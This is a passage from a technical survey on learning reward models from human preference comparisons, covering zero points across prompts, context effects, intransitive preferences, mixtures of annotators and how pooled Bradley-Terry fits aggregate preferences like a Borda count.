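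Fixed thresholds transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six main models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer data kept between 26% and 35% in the other half, but between 46% and 60% in the later HelpSteer2 dataset. Part of the increase may be legitimate, since the responses in HelpSteer2 come from different sources and may be better, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

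### Ways to fix the zero point

Comparing responses to different prompts connects the groups directly. Sun and colleagues argue that it also makes annotation more accurate, because two responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as it does within them, the variance of the reward differences doubles and accuracy rises to 72.5%, by their figures. In their experiments with six language models and 40,000 labels, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt ones. The advantage was greatest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and largely disappeared when their quality varied widely.

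However, the annotators in these experiments were other reward models, which assign every response a number and can compare a poem with a program as easily as two poems. People may find such a comparison strange or interpret it in different ways. One person might judge which text does its job better, and another which they would rather read. Sun and colleagues also evaluated the resulting models by how well they picked the best response to a single prompt, which requires no common zero point. Their results therefore support using cross-prompt comparisons as training data, but do not show that human answers would establish a common zero point. Each such comparison also uses a label that could have improved the ranking within a prompt.

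Ratings avoid the strange question, and the Poolwise experiments show that they can improve selection. But people use rating scales differently. If one strict person rates all the responses to a prompt, those responses look worse than they are. Assigning raters at random, or having several people rate each prompt, reduces the problem but requires more labels. Ratings also have to mean the same thing across tasks, and a 3 for a poem may not represent the same satisfaction as a 3 for code.

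The two anchors of Fang and colleagues take less effort to label than full ratings, because people only have to place each response in one of three classes, such as bad, normal and good. The anchors fix both the scale and the zero point, provided the thresholds between classes stay the same across prompts. An external reward model can supply the labels cheaply, but if developers trained it only on same-prompt comparisons, its own zero points are arbitrary, and the new model inherits them through the anchors.

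Subtracting the mean score of reference responses, as in Poolwise, requires generating several extra responses per prompt but no human labels. A positive score then means that a response is better than a typical response to the same prompt from the models that generated the references. This is useful for finding prompts where a new model has improved. It is the wrong measure for selecting the most helpful responses overall, because a mediocre answer to a prompt that other models answer badly gets a higher score than a good answer to an easy prompt.

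## Weights that depend on the pair being compared

With constant weights, a rival option affects a choice only through its reward. Two rivals with the same reward are interchangeable, even if one closely resembles the option they compete with and the other is very different. If people give accuracy more weight when comparing an option with one rival than with another, a single weight for accuracy is wrong, even when the prompt, the question and the person stay the same.

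The best-known context effects need at least three options, so they can't explain why a model fits pairwise choices badly. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, list three. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In the compromise effect, people lean towards the middle option. In the similarity effect, options that resemble each other divide the choices between them, as with the red and blue buses.

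### Attention and cycles with two options

The other option in a pair can still influence which attributes people notice. Amos Tversky showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that this can lead some people to choose in cycles. He offered them pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning fell slightly at each step while the prize rose. These people ignored the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize. But they took the better chance when choosing between the first gamble and the last, where the difference in chances was too large to ignore. Constant weights cannot produce this pattern, because they give every small difference a small effect, and these effects add up along the series.

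Full cycles are the extreme case. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) sets out three conditions of differing strength that describe how consistent noisy choices are. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time.

| Stochastic transitivity | How often A must beat C | What a violation rules out |
|---|---|---|
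| Strong | At least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities | One reward per item with the same noise in every pair |
| Moderate | At least as often as the smaller of the two | One reward per item with normal noise, even if the noise is correlated between items |
| Weak | At least half the time | One reward per item, even if the amount of noise differs from pair to pair |

The first row holds because A's lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either. For the second row, let $d$ be the difference in reward between two items and $s$ the standard deviation of the difference in their noise. The standard deviation for A and C is at most the sum of the other two, so

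$$\frac{d_{AC}}{s_{AC}} \ge \frac{d_{AB} + d_{BC}}{s_{AB} + s_{BC}} \ge \min\left(\frac{d_{AB}}{s_{AB}}, \frac{d_{BC}}{s_{BC}}\right)$$

A shared trait such as a dislike of buses can therefore break strong transitivity but not moderate transitivity. In the third row, the item with the higher reward wins more than half the time however noisy the pair is, so the majority choices can't form a cycle.

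The absence of a cycle is weak evidence that a single reward function fits the choices. *The Network HHD* (2020) compares two sets of three items. In the first, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and C beats A 49% of the time, so there is no cycle. In the second, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 51% of the time, which is a cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around the loop would add up to zero. They add up to 9.15 in the first set and only 0.12 in the second, so Bradley-Terry fits the second set almost exactly, despite the cycle, and fits the first badly.

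### The salient feature model

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people have one set of weights but use only some of the attributes in each comparison. If $\tau(i,j)$ is the list of attributes that stand out when people compare items $i$ and $j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})\right)$$

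where $x_{ik}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for item $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight. When every attribute is on the list for every pair, this is the ordinary conditional logit.

The analyst has to specify the list in advance. Bower and Balzano use the $t$ attributes with the largest variance within the pair. The variance of two numbers around their mean is a quarter of their squared difference, so these are the $t$ attributes on which the two items differ most. The rule depends on the units of measurement, since length in words varies far more than length in pages.

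Three invented responses show how common weights can lead to a cycle. Each attribute has a weight of 0.5, and people judge each pair using only the attribute that differs most between the two responses.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Reward from all three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

A and B differ by 4 in accuracy but only by 2 in clarity and in brevity, so people look only at accuracy, and A wins with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. In the same way, B beats C on clarity and C beats A on brevity, each 88% of the time. Somebody who considered all three attributes would find the responses equally good. Common weights are therefore not enough for one reward function to fit pairwise choices, because people also have to apply all the weights in every comparison.

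In Bower and Balzano's model, the reward from all the attributes still gives the order in which people would rank the items if they considered all of them together. The aim is to recover that order from pairwise choices that distort it.

### District shapes and shoes

Their main example comes from research by Aaron Kaufman, Gary King and Mayya Komisarchik on the shapes of US legislative districts. Respondents saw two districts and picked the more compact one. District A beat district B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C 70% of the time. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B. Under Bradley-Terry, the results against C imply that A should beat B only 53% of the time.

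Bower and Balzano attribute this to salience. When people compare A with B or C, how far each district departs from a convex shape stands out. B and C look alike in this and many other respects, so people comparing those two have to consider every feature.

They fitted their model to 5,150 comparisons of districts, described by 27 geometric attributes, and used the resulting weights to rank districts in seven test sets that other respondents had ranked in full. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

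| Test set | Salient features | Constant weights, all attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Shiny2 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| UG1-j1 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| UG1-j2 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| UG1-j3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| UG1-j4 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| UG1-j5 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The salient feature model did better than constant weights on six of the seven sets. It also beat a small neural network on six, so flexibility alone does not explain the improvement.

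The evidence that people's weights depend on the pair is less clear. Of the 48 sets of three districts with all comparisons available, 17 violate strong transitivity and 3 violate moderate transitivity, but none violates weak transitivity. One reward per district could therefore account for the majority choices in every set if some pairs were noisier than others. Xing described this ambiguity, in which a near-even split may reflect either similar quality or little attention. Sampling error will also have caused some of the 17 violations.

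Twenty pairs of districts appear in both the direct comparisons and the full rankings. In four of them, the district that usually won the direct comparison usually ranked lower. Extra noise in a pair can't reverse the majority choice, so these reversals suggest that people consider different things when comparing two districts than when ranking them, unless the pairs were so close that chance decided them.

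The second dataset, UT Zappos50K, gave no such support. People saw two shoes and picked the one that was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. Bower and Balzano predicted held-out choices for each of the four questions, separately for easy and hard pairs. Compared with constant weights on all the attributes, the salient feature model was more accurate in one of the eight tests, equally accurate in three and less accurate in four. No difference exceeded two percentage points, which is within the variation between random splits of the data.

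Salience therefore helped turn pairwise choices into a ranking of districts, but did not help predict the shoe choices. Both tasks asked people to judge how much of a property an item has, not which item they liked better.

### The linear context logit

Instead of switching attributes on and off, Tomlinson and Benson let every weight shift gradually with the options on offer. Their linear context logit gives the options in a set $C$ the weights

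$$\theta_C = \theta + A\bar{x}_C$$

where $\bar{x}_C$ is the average of the options' attributes and $\theta$ is the list of weights when those averages are all zero. $A$ is a square table of numbers. Its entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the amount by which the weight of attribute $p$ rises when the average of attribute $q$ rises by one unit. With $d$ attributes there are $d$ weights in $\theta$ and $d^2$ entries in $A$. If all the entries are zero, the model is an ordinary conditional logit, so the usual likelihood-ratio test applies.

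Tomlinson and Benson illustrate the model with four restaurants, whose attributes are measured from an average of zero.

| Restaurant | Price | Speed of service | Wine selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Quick Taco | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 |

The starting weights are −1 for price, 1 for speed and 1 for wine. The only two nonzero entries in $A$ lower the weight of speed by 1 and raise the weight of wine by 1 each time the average price rises by 1. Diners therefore care about speed when the options are cheap and about wine when they are expensive. The weights and resulting choices for three of the pairs are as follows.

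| Pair | Average price | Weights of price, speed and wine | Chance that the first restaurant wins | Same chance with constant weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express, Quick Taco | −1 | −1, 2, 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Burger Express, Steak Deluxe | 0 | −1, 1, 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Steak Deluxe, Château Caviar | 1 | −1, 0, 2 | 12% | 88% |

In the last pair, Steak Deluxe is 3 units faster and Château Caviar has 1 more unit of wine selection. With constant weights, the difference in speed outweighs the difference in wine selection, so diners usually choose Steak Deluxe. With weights that depend on the pair, speed gets no weight when both options are expensive, so diners usually choose Château Caviar.

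### A curved reward or a context effect

When a set has only two options, some of what looks like a context effect comes from a curved reward function. Suppose length, measured in hundreds of words, is the only attribute, and its weight starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for every hundred words in the pair's average length. For responses of 100 and 200 words, the average is 1.5 and the weight is 0.7, so people prefer the longer response. For responses of 700 and 800 words, the weight is −0.5, so they prefer the shorter one.

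The reward function $r(x) = x - 0.1x^2$ leads to the same choices, and it scores each response without reference to its rival. It describes a person who likes responses of about 500 words. It gives 0.9 and 1.6 for the first two responses, a difference of 0.7, and 2.1 and 1.6 for the other two, a difference of −0.5.

The general case follows from the same algebra. For two options with attributes $x_1$ and $x_2$, the average is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so the log-odds of the first against the second are

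$$\left(\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}A(x_1 + x_2)\right)^\top (x_1 - x_2)$$

Any square table $A$ is the sum of a symmetric part $S = (A + A^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $K = (A - A^\top)/2$. In the symmetric part, the effect of price on the weight of wine equals the effect of wine on the weight of price. In the antisymmetric part, the two effects are equal and opposite. Multiplying out the log-odds and collecting terms gives

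$$\left(\theta^\top x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^\top S x_1\right) - \left(\theta^\top x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^\top S x_2\right) + x_1^\top K x_2$$

The first two brackets apply the same function to each option, so the symmetric part amounts to one reward function, $r(x) = \theta^\top x + \frac{1}{2}x^\top S x$, which includes squares and products of the attributes and has no context effects. Only the last term involves both options at once. With a single attribute, $K$ must be zero, which is why the length example reduced to a curve.

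In general, no single reward can reproduce the term $x_1^\top K x_2$. Around a loop of three options, the reward differences cancel and the remaining terms add up to

$$x_1^\top K x_2 + x_2^\top K x_3 + x_3^\top K x_1 = (x_2 - x_1)^\top K (x_3 - x_1)$$

With two attributes, the sum is proportional to the area of the triangle that the three options form on a graph of one attribute against the other, so it is zero when the options lie on a straight line. A developer who edits responses to change only their length can therefore learn about curvature but can't detect this kind of context effect.

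Quick Taco beats Château Caviar, and Château Caviar beats Steak Deluxe, each with log-odds of 2. Under a single reward function, Quick Taco would then beat Steak Deluxe with log-odds of 4, or 98% of the time, but in the linear context logit they tie. If Quick Taco's service were slower, at 0.9 instead of 1, Steak Deluxe would beat it just over half the time, and the preferences among the three restaurants would form a cycle.

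Rejecting constant linear weights in pairwise data is therefore not evidence that people's weights depend on the rival. Testing for that dependence requires three models: one with constant weights, one that adds squares and products of the attributes to the reward ($d(d+1)/2$ more parameters), and one that also adds the antisymmetric part (another $d(d-1)/2$). The improvement from the first model to the second is evidence of curvature, and only the improvement from the second to the third can be evidence of a context effect. Even that improvement might come from a more complicated curve, because in a limited set of pairs its effects may resemble those of the antisymmetric part. Comparing the same three options with each other many times avoids this problem, because no reward function, however curved, can violate the loop condition.

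### Tests on pairs and on larger sets

Tomlinson and Benson compared constant weights with the linear context logit on seven versions of existing choice data, four of them pairwise. The two district datasets contain the same choices, but the "smart" version keeps only six attributes that Kaufman and colleagues had found to predict compactness well. The prediction error is the position of the chosen option in the model's ranking of the set, from 0 for first to 1 for last. For pairs, it is the share of choices the model predicts wrongly.

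| Data | Options | Choices | Test statistic | p | Error with constant weights | Error with context | p of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District-smart | 2 | 5,376 | 297 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.401 | 0.376 | 0.096 |
| District | 2 | 5,376 | 367 | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.0099 |
| Car-A | 2 | 2,675 | 16 | 0.44 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 1.0 |
| Car-B | 2 | 2,206 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.25 |
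| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 97 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.31 |
| Car-alt | 6 | 4,654 | 1,320 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.294 | 0.266 | 0.00022 |
| Expedia | Up to 38 | 276,593 | 3,712 | < 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.386 | 0.380 | < 10⁻¹⁶ |

Tomlinson and Benson ran many tests, so they count a result as significant only if p is below 0.001. By that standard, district-smart is the only pairwise dataset for which the test rejects constant weights. Repeated answers from the same respondents may have inflated the test statistic for district-smart, but the 5% threshold for 36 degrees of freedom is 51, so the inflation would have to be almost sixfold to change the result.

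The improvement is small, however. The typical probability the model gave the respondent's actual choice rose from 52.9% to 54.3%. On held-out choices, the error rate fell from 40.1% to 37.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that divides people into groups, each with its own constant weights, had an error rate of 32.7% on the same choices, although it fitted the full data less well.

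The rejection also doesn't show that the rival district affected how people judged a district. Of the 36 extra parameters, 21 describe curvature and 15 describe dependence on the pair, but Tomlinson and Benson report only one joint statistic for all 36. People may just have judged each district by a curved function of its six attributes.

The test does not reject constant weights on either dataset of hypothetical cars. For car-B, the overview of the data counts five attributes, but the appendix lists seven: three body types, manual transmission, engine capacity, hybrid engine and all-wheel drive. The reported p-value of 1.0 matches seven attributes, which require 49 extra parameters. Five attributes would require only 25, and p would be about 0.75.

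Some of these parameters have no effect on the choices. For instance, the square of a yes-or-no attribute carries the same information as the attribute itself, so the data cannot separate its curvature from its weight. According to the appendix, the car-A data can determine only 16 of the model's 20 parameters, the car-B data 34 of 56, and the full district data 368 of 756. Counting only the extra parameters that the data can determine lowers p to about 0.2 for car-A, a little over 0.8 for car-B and 0.16 for the full district data, none of which is close to a rejection.

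All three datasets with larger sets reject constant weights. But two of them have a problem that randomly chosen pairs would not have, because what people already want can affect which options they see. The car-alt survey offered people vehicles similar to the one they already planned to buy, so those who wanted a truck saw more trucks. In the fitted model, people appear to like trucks more when the set contains more of them. Tomlinson and Benson found out how the survey had chosen its sets only after this result made them suspicious. Expedia's hotel searches have a similar problem, since the list people see may already reflect what they want.

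The sushi survey offered each person ten randomly chosen kinds of sushi. People who saw oilier selections were more averse to oily sushi (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for this effect alone). Tomlinson and Benson suggest that the menu caused this aversion. Random selection rules out the truck problem but not curvature, in which people mind each further degree of oiliness more than the last.

Choices from sets of three or more options could distinguish even the symmetric part of $A$ from curvature in the reward function. Under the linear context logit, the odds between two options in such a set depend on the attributes of the others, because these affect the average. With a curved reward function, the other options have no effect on those odds. To use this difference, the analyst must compare the linear context logit with a model that already has squares and products, whereas Tomlinson and Benson compare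 it with a purely linear model.

### Preference models that allow cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a similar formula for training language models, called the general preference model. This model gives each response a list of numbers $v$ instead of a single reward. The log-odds of response $i$ against response $j$ are $v_i^\top R v_j$, where $R$ is antisymmetric, so swapping the responses reverses the sign. With $2k$ numbers per response, the model can reproduce any pattern of log-odds among $k$ responses, including any cycle. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which $v_i = (r_i, 1)$, where $r_i$ is the reward, and the log-odds are $r_i - r_j$.

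*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two numbers per response cannot represent three responses that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. With two numbers, each response is an arrow on a plane, and one arrow beats another if the second lies less than half a turn from it in a fixed direction. Three arrows that form a cycle must be spread around the whole circle, but a fourth arrow can beat all three only if they lie within the same half. Longer lists of numbers can represent this case, but the paper proves that for any fixed length, there is some cycle that cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members.

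Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward to the log-odds:

$$r_i - r_j + v_i^\top W v_j$$

where $W$ is antisymmetric. A response with a high enough reward then beats every member of the cycle. This has the same form as the linear context logit for pairs, with learned numbers in place of measured attributes. The split between the two parts is unique only if the numbers in $v$ average zero across responses. Otherwise, as the Bradley-Terry case above shows, the second part can contain a reward of its own.

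On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, a version built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it scored 1.23% higher than the baselines. Huang and colleagues highlight its performance on the benchmark's section on ties. A modest gain in accuracy doesn't show that people's preferences contain cycles, since extra parameters can improve predictions for other reasons.

### Whether people's preferences over responses contain cycles

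Direct evidence about people is scarce. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but they examined transitivity in language models acting as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also counts cycles in language models' judgments, on two preference datasets. Such cycles matter to developers who use these models as annotators, but a model's inconsistency may have little to do with what people prefer.

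*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how developers prepared the data for a family of reward models. It states that human preferences are often intransitive and depend on context. But when labels form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model, the developers treat this as a labelling problem and correct the labels or give them less weight. A good fit to the adjusted data is therefore not evidence that the original choices had no cycles.

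Some cycles are due to noise alone. If people have no preference among three responses and each pair receives one vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, Bradley-Terry still predicts a cycle 13% of the time, so a 10% cycle rate in such triples is lower than a single reward function would produce. The observed rate is best compared with the rate expected under the fitted rewards, not with zero.

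*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers a panel of at least three people who each rank all the responses consistently, with the rankings drawn at random from a Plackett-Luce model. As the number of responses grows, the probability that the panel's majority votes contain a cycle approaches 1. These cycles arise because the panel is small. The population it is drawn from has no cycle, because the pairwise probabilities under Plackett-Luce satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly.

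A population's choices can also form a lasting cycle when each person is consistent, if their tastes differ in certain ways. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three people choosing between red, green and blue.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
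| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. These majorities form a cycle even though nobody's weights depend on the pair being compared, and collecting more votes from similar people would only confirm the cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains the cycles in language models' own choices the same way, by treating the choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

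In the colour example, Bradley-Terry gives all three colours the same reward, so small accidents of training determine which one a language model favours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose choosing at random instead, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would win a majority against the result. Each colour would get a probability of one third here, while an option that beats every other would get a probability of 1. The method needs only the majority margins, so a developer can use it without knowing whether a cycle comes from individuals or from a mixture of people.

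To learn whether the weights depend on the pair, researchers would have to ask the same person to compare the same three responses many times, with enough other questions in between to keep the person from repeating remembered answers. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 16 of 20 comparisons, neither a mixture of people nor ordinary noise plausibly explains the result.

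## What a pooled fit learns when weights differ

When contexts have different weights, a single set of weights fitted to all of them still settles on a definite value as the data grows. That value depends on people's preferences and on which comparisons the analyst collected. This section shows what the value is and when it is accurate enough to use.

### The closest reward function

Suppose people choose one response over another with probability $p$, and a candidate reward function predicts $q$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between the two:

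$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The gap is zero when the prediction is exact. If the true probability is 73%, a prediction of 50% gives a gap of 0.11, and a prediction of 27% gives 0.46.

Pukdee and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average of these gaps, weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. Training therefore finds the reward function in the model family that comes closest to people's actual choice probabilities, averaged over that mix of comparisons. If some reward function in the family matches every probability, every gap is zero, and the mix affects only how precisely the analyst can estimate that function. If none does, the fit must trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, and the most frequently compared pairs count most.

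### Length with opposite weights

Suppose length has a weight of +1 in one context and −1 in another, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of length. The longer response wins 73% of the time in the first context and 27% in the second. If three quarters of the comparisons come from the first context, the longer response wins

$$0.75 \times 0.731 + 0.25 \times 0.269 = 0.616$$

of all comparisons. A fit without interactions has only one weight, and the best it can do is match this overall rate. The log-odds of 0.616 are 0.47, so the estimated weight is +0.47. It is too small for the first context and has the wrong sign for the second, where the fit predicts that the longer response will win 62% of the time. If three quarters of the comparisons came from the second context instead, the weight would be −0.47. With equal shares it would be 0, and the analyst might conclude that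 nobody cares about length.

The share of comparisons is not the only thing that matters. In general, the fitted weight $b$ solves

$$\sum_c s_c\, d_c \left(p_c - \sigma(b\, d_c)\right) = 0$$

where $s_c$ is the share of comparisons from context $c$, $d_c$ is the difference in length there, and $p_c$ is how often the longer response wins. Suppose the first context still supplies three quarters of the comparisons, but pairs in the second now differ by three units instead of one. The fitted weight becomes −0.23. A minority of the comparisons has reversed the sign, because pairs with large differences affect the slope more. When reward differences are small, the fitted weight is roughly an average of the true weights, in which each context counts in proportion to its number of comparisons times the mean squared difference in the attribute.

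Recording the context and adding an interaction solves the problem, as in the earlier formula for medical questions and stories, but the analyst must know what distinguishes the contexts.

### Mixtures of people

Differences between people have the same effect as differences between prompts. Suppose half of a population gives each additional hundred words a weight of 2 and the other half gives it a weight of 0. They compare responses of 100, 200 and 300 words. The first group prefers the 200-word response to the 100-word one 88% of the time, and the 300-word response to the 100-word one 98% of the time. The second group picks at random. Across the population, a response wins 69% of the time against one that is a hundred words shorter, and 74% of the time against one that is two hundred words shorter.

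Each person's choices fit Bradley-Terry exactly, but the population's do not. Under Bradley-Terry, odds of 2.23 to 1 for each hundred-word step would multiply to about 5 to 1 over two steps, a probability of 83%, but the actual figure is 74%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones.

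Economists handle such populations with the mixed logit model, which replaces the single list of weights with a distribution of weights across people. With $\mu$ for that distribution, the probability of choosing $j$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(j \mid S) = \int \frac{e^{\beta^\top z_j}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{\beta^\top z_k}}\, d\mu(\beta)$$

This is an average of ordinary conditional logits. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) calls this version random coefficients logit and reserves "mixed logit" for mixtures in which each person's reward can be any function of the attributes. Empirical papers, it notes, often use the terms interchangeably.

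Mixed logit can reproduce the bus passengers' choices. Suppose half the commuters give any bus a reward of 5 relative to the train and the other half give it −5. With a single bus, the population splits evenly between bus and train. When both the red and the blue bus run, the train's share is still 49.5%. The population violates independence of irrelevant alternatives even though every commuter satisfies it, because nearly all riders of both buses come from the same half.

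Sandomirskiy and colleagues also give a reason to expect one distribution of weights to hold everywhere. They consider a driver who chooses between trips that differ in revenue, time, fuel and mileage, and they impose three conditions:

- A trip that is at least as good in every respect is at least as likely to be chosen.
- A tiny change in the outcomes has only a tiny effect on the probabilities.
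- The predicted probabilities for one decision are the same whether the analyst models it alone or together with an unrelated decision.

Random coefficients logit, with the same distribution for every set of options, is the only rule that satisfies all three. The argument relies on outcomes that add up across decisions, as money and time do. It is less obvious what it would mean to add one answer's clarity to another's.

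Mixed logit has begun to appear in reward learning. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that each person's weights are drawn from an unknown population distribution, and studies whether a single model can infer a new person's weights from a few of their comparisons.

Without several comparisons per person, the mixture may be impossible to recover. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies a population of two types of people, each with its own Bradley-Terry rewards. Four items give six pairwise probabilities, but there are seven unknowns (three rewards for each type and the share of the first type). Five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* reports that with at least five items and comparisons of every pair, two types are generically identifiable, meaning the analyst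 can recover them except in a negligible set of special cases. Datasets that compare each response only once fall far short of these requirements.

### Why pooled rewards follow the Borda count

Analysts cannot model the mixture if they do not know who made each comparison or under what instructions. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one.

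They prove that if the comparisons cover all pairs equally, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The proof is short in the case without a penalty on the size of the rewards. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each option's reward is zero:

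$$\sum_{b \ne a} \left(P(a \text{ beats } b) - \sigma(r_a - r_b)\right) = 0$$

Each option's predicted wins therefore add up to its actual wins. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. This holds even if Bradley-Terry describes the choices poorly.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people choose between colours. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green, so blue would beat either of the other colours in a majority vote. But red has the highest Borda score, with 7 to blue's 6 and green's 2, because it never comes last. With green's reward set to zero, the Bradley-Terry fit gives red 1.55 and blue 1.24, and so predicts that red will be chosen over blue 58% of the time, when the actual figure is 40%. Without green, the fit would match the 40% exactly and put blue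 first.

The ranking also depends on the mix of comparisons. If people compared red with blue more than twice as often as they compared either colour with green, the fit would put blue first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that Bradley-Terry may not match the plain Borda count when some pairs are compared more often than others.

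People who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, the scores would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive, which is well known for the Borda rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function together determine how the fit combines people's preferences.

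### Borda count and average reward

The result can be judged against the majority's favourite or against the average reward across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking agrees with the average reward when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, which means that each option's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution and small differences between draws have some probability. Hidden context need not act this way when it affects some options much more than others.

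Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader who compare summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other summaries and so has the highest Borda count. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at large reward differences, so a reader who prefers the long summary by 3 raises its win rate only slightly more than a reader who prefers it by 2.

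In another of their examples, two equally common types of people compare three responses. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first response above the second. The examples already assume unlimited comparisons, so more data would not help.

Shirali and colleagues examined how often this might happen by estimating rewards for groups of respondents from their answers to 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them. These figures suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived examples, but they depend on the model that converts shares of answers into rewards, because the respondents had not compared options in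 pairs.

### Strength of preference in anonymous data

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer essay tips to grant information by 1 unit of reward, while the other 20% prefer the grant information by 10. The average reward is then 1.2 higher for the grant information. But the tips win 58.5% of comparisons, so a pooled fit assigns them a reward 0.34 higher.

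A population in which everybody preferred the tips by 0.34 would produce the same 58.5%. The two populations have opposite average preferences but produce identical data, so no method could use these comparisons to tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this kind for people who always pick the option with the higher reward, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous choice model, including Bradley-Terry.

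Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much can be lost. Each person's utility for each option lies between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\beta$ turns utility differences into log-odds. At $\beta = 5$, a person with utilities of 1 and 0 for two options picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

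$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. Even with unlimited data, the best method may therefore deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility.

For large $\beta$, the Borda rule's distortion is at least about twice this bound. Nash learning from human feedback, which approximates the maximal lotteries that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend, meets the bound. When training includes a penalty for departing from the original language model, RLHF's distortion can rise exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning's stays at about $\beta/2$. These are worst cases over all possible populations, and a typical population may lose much less.

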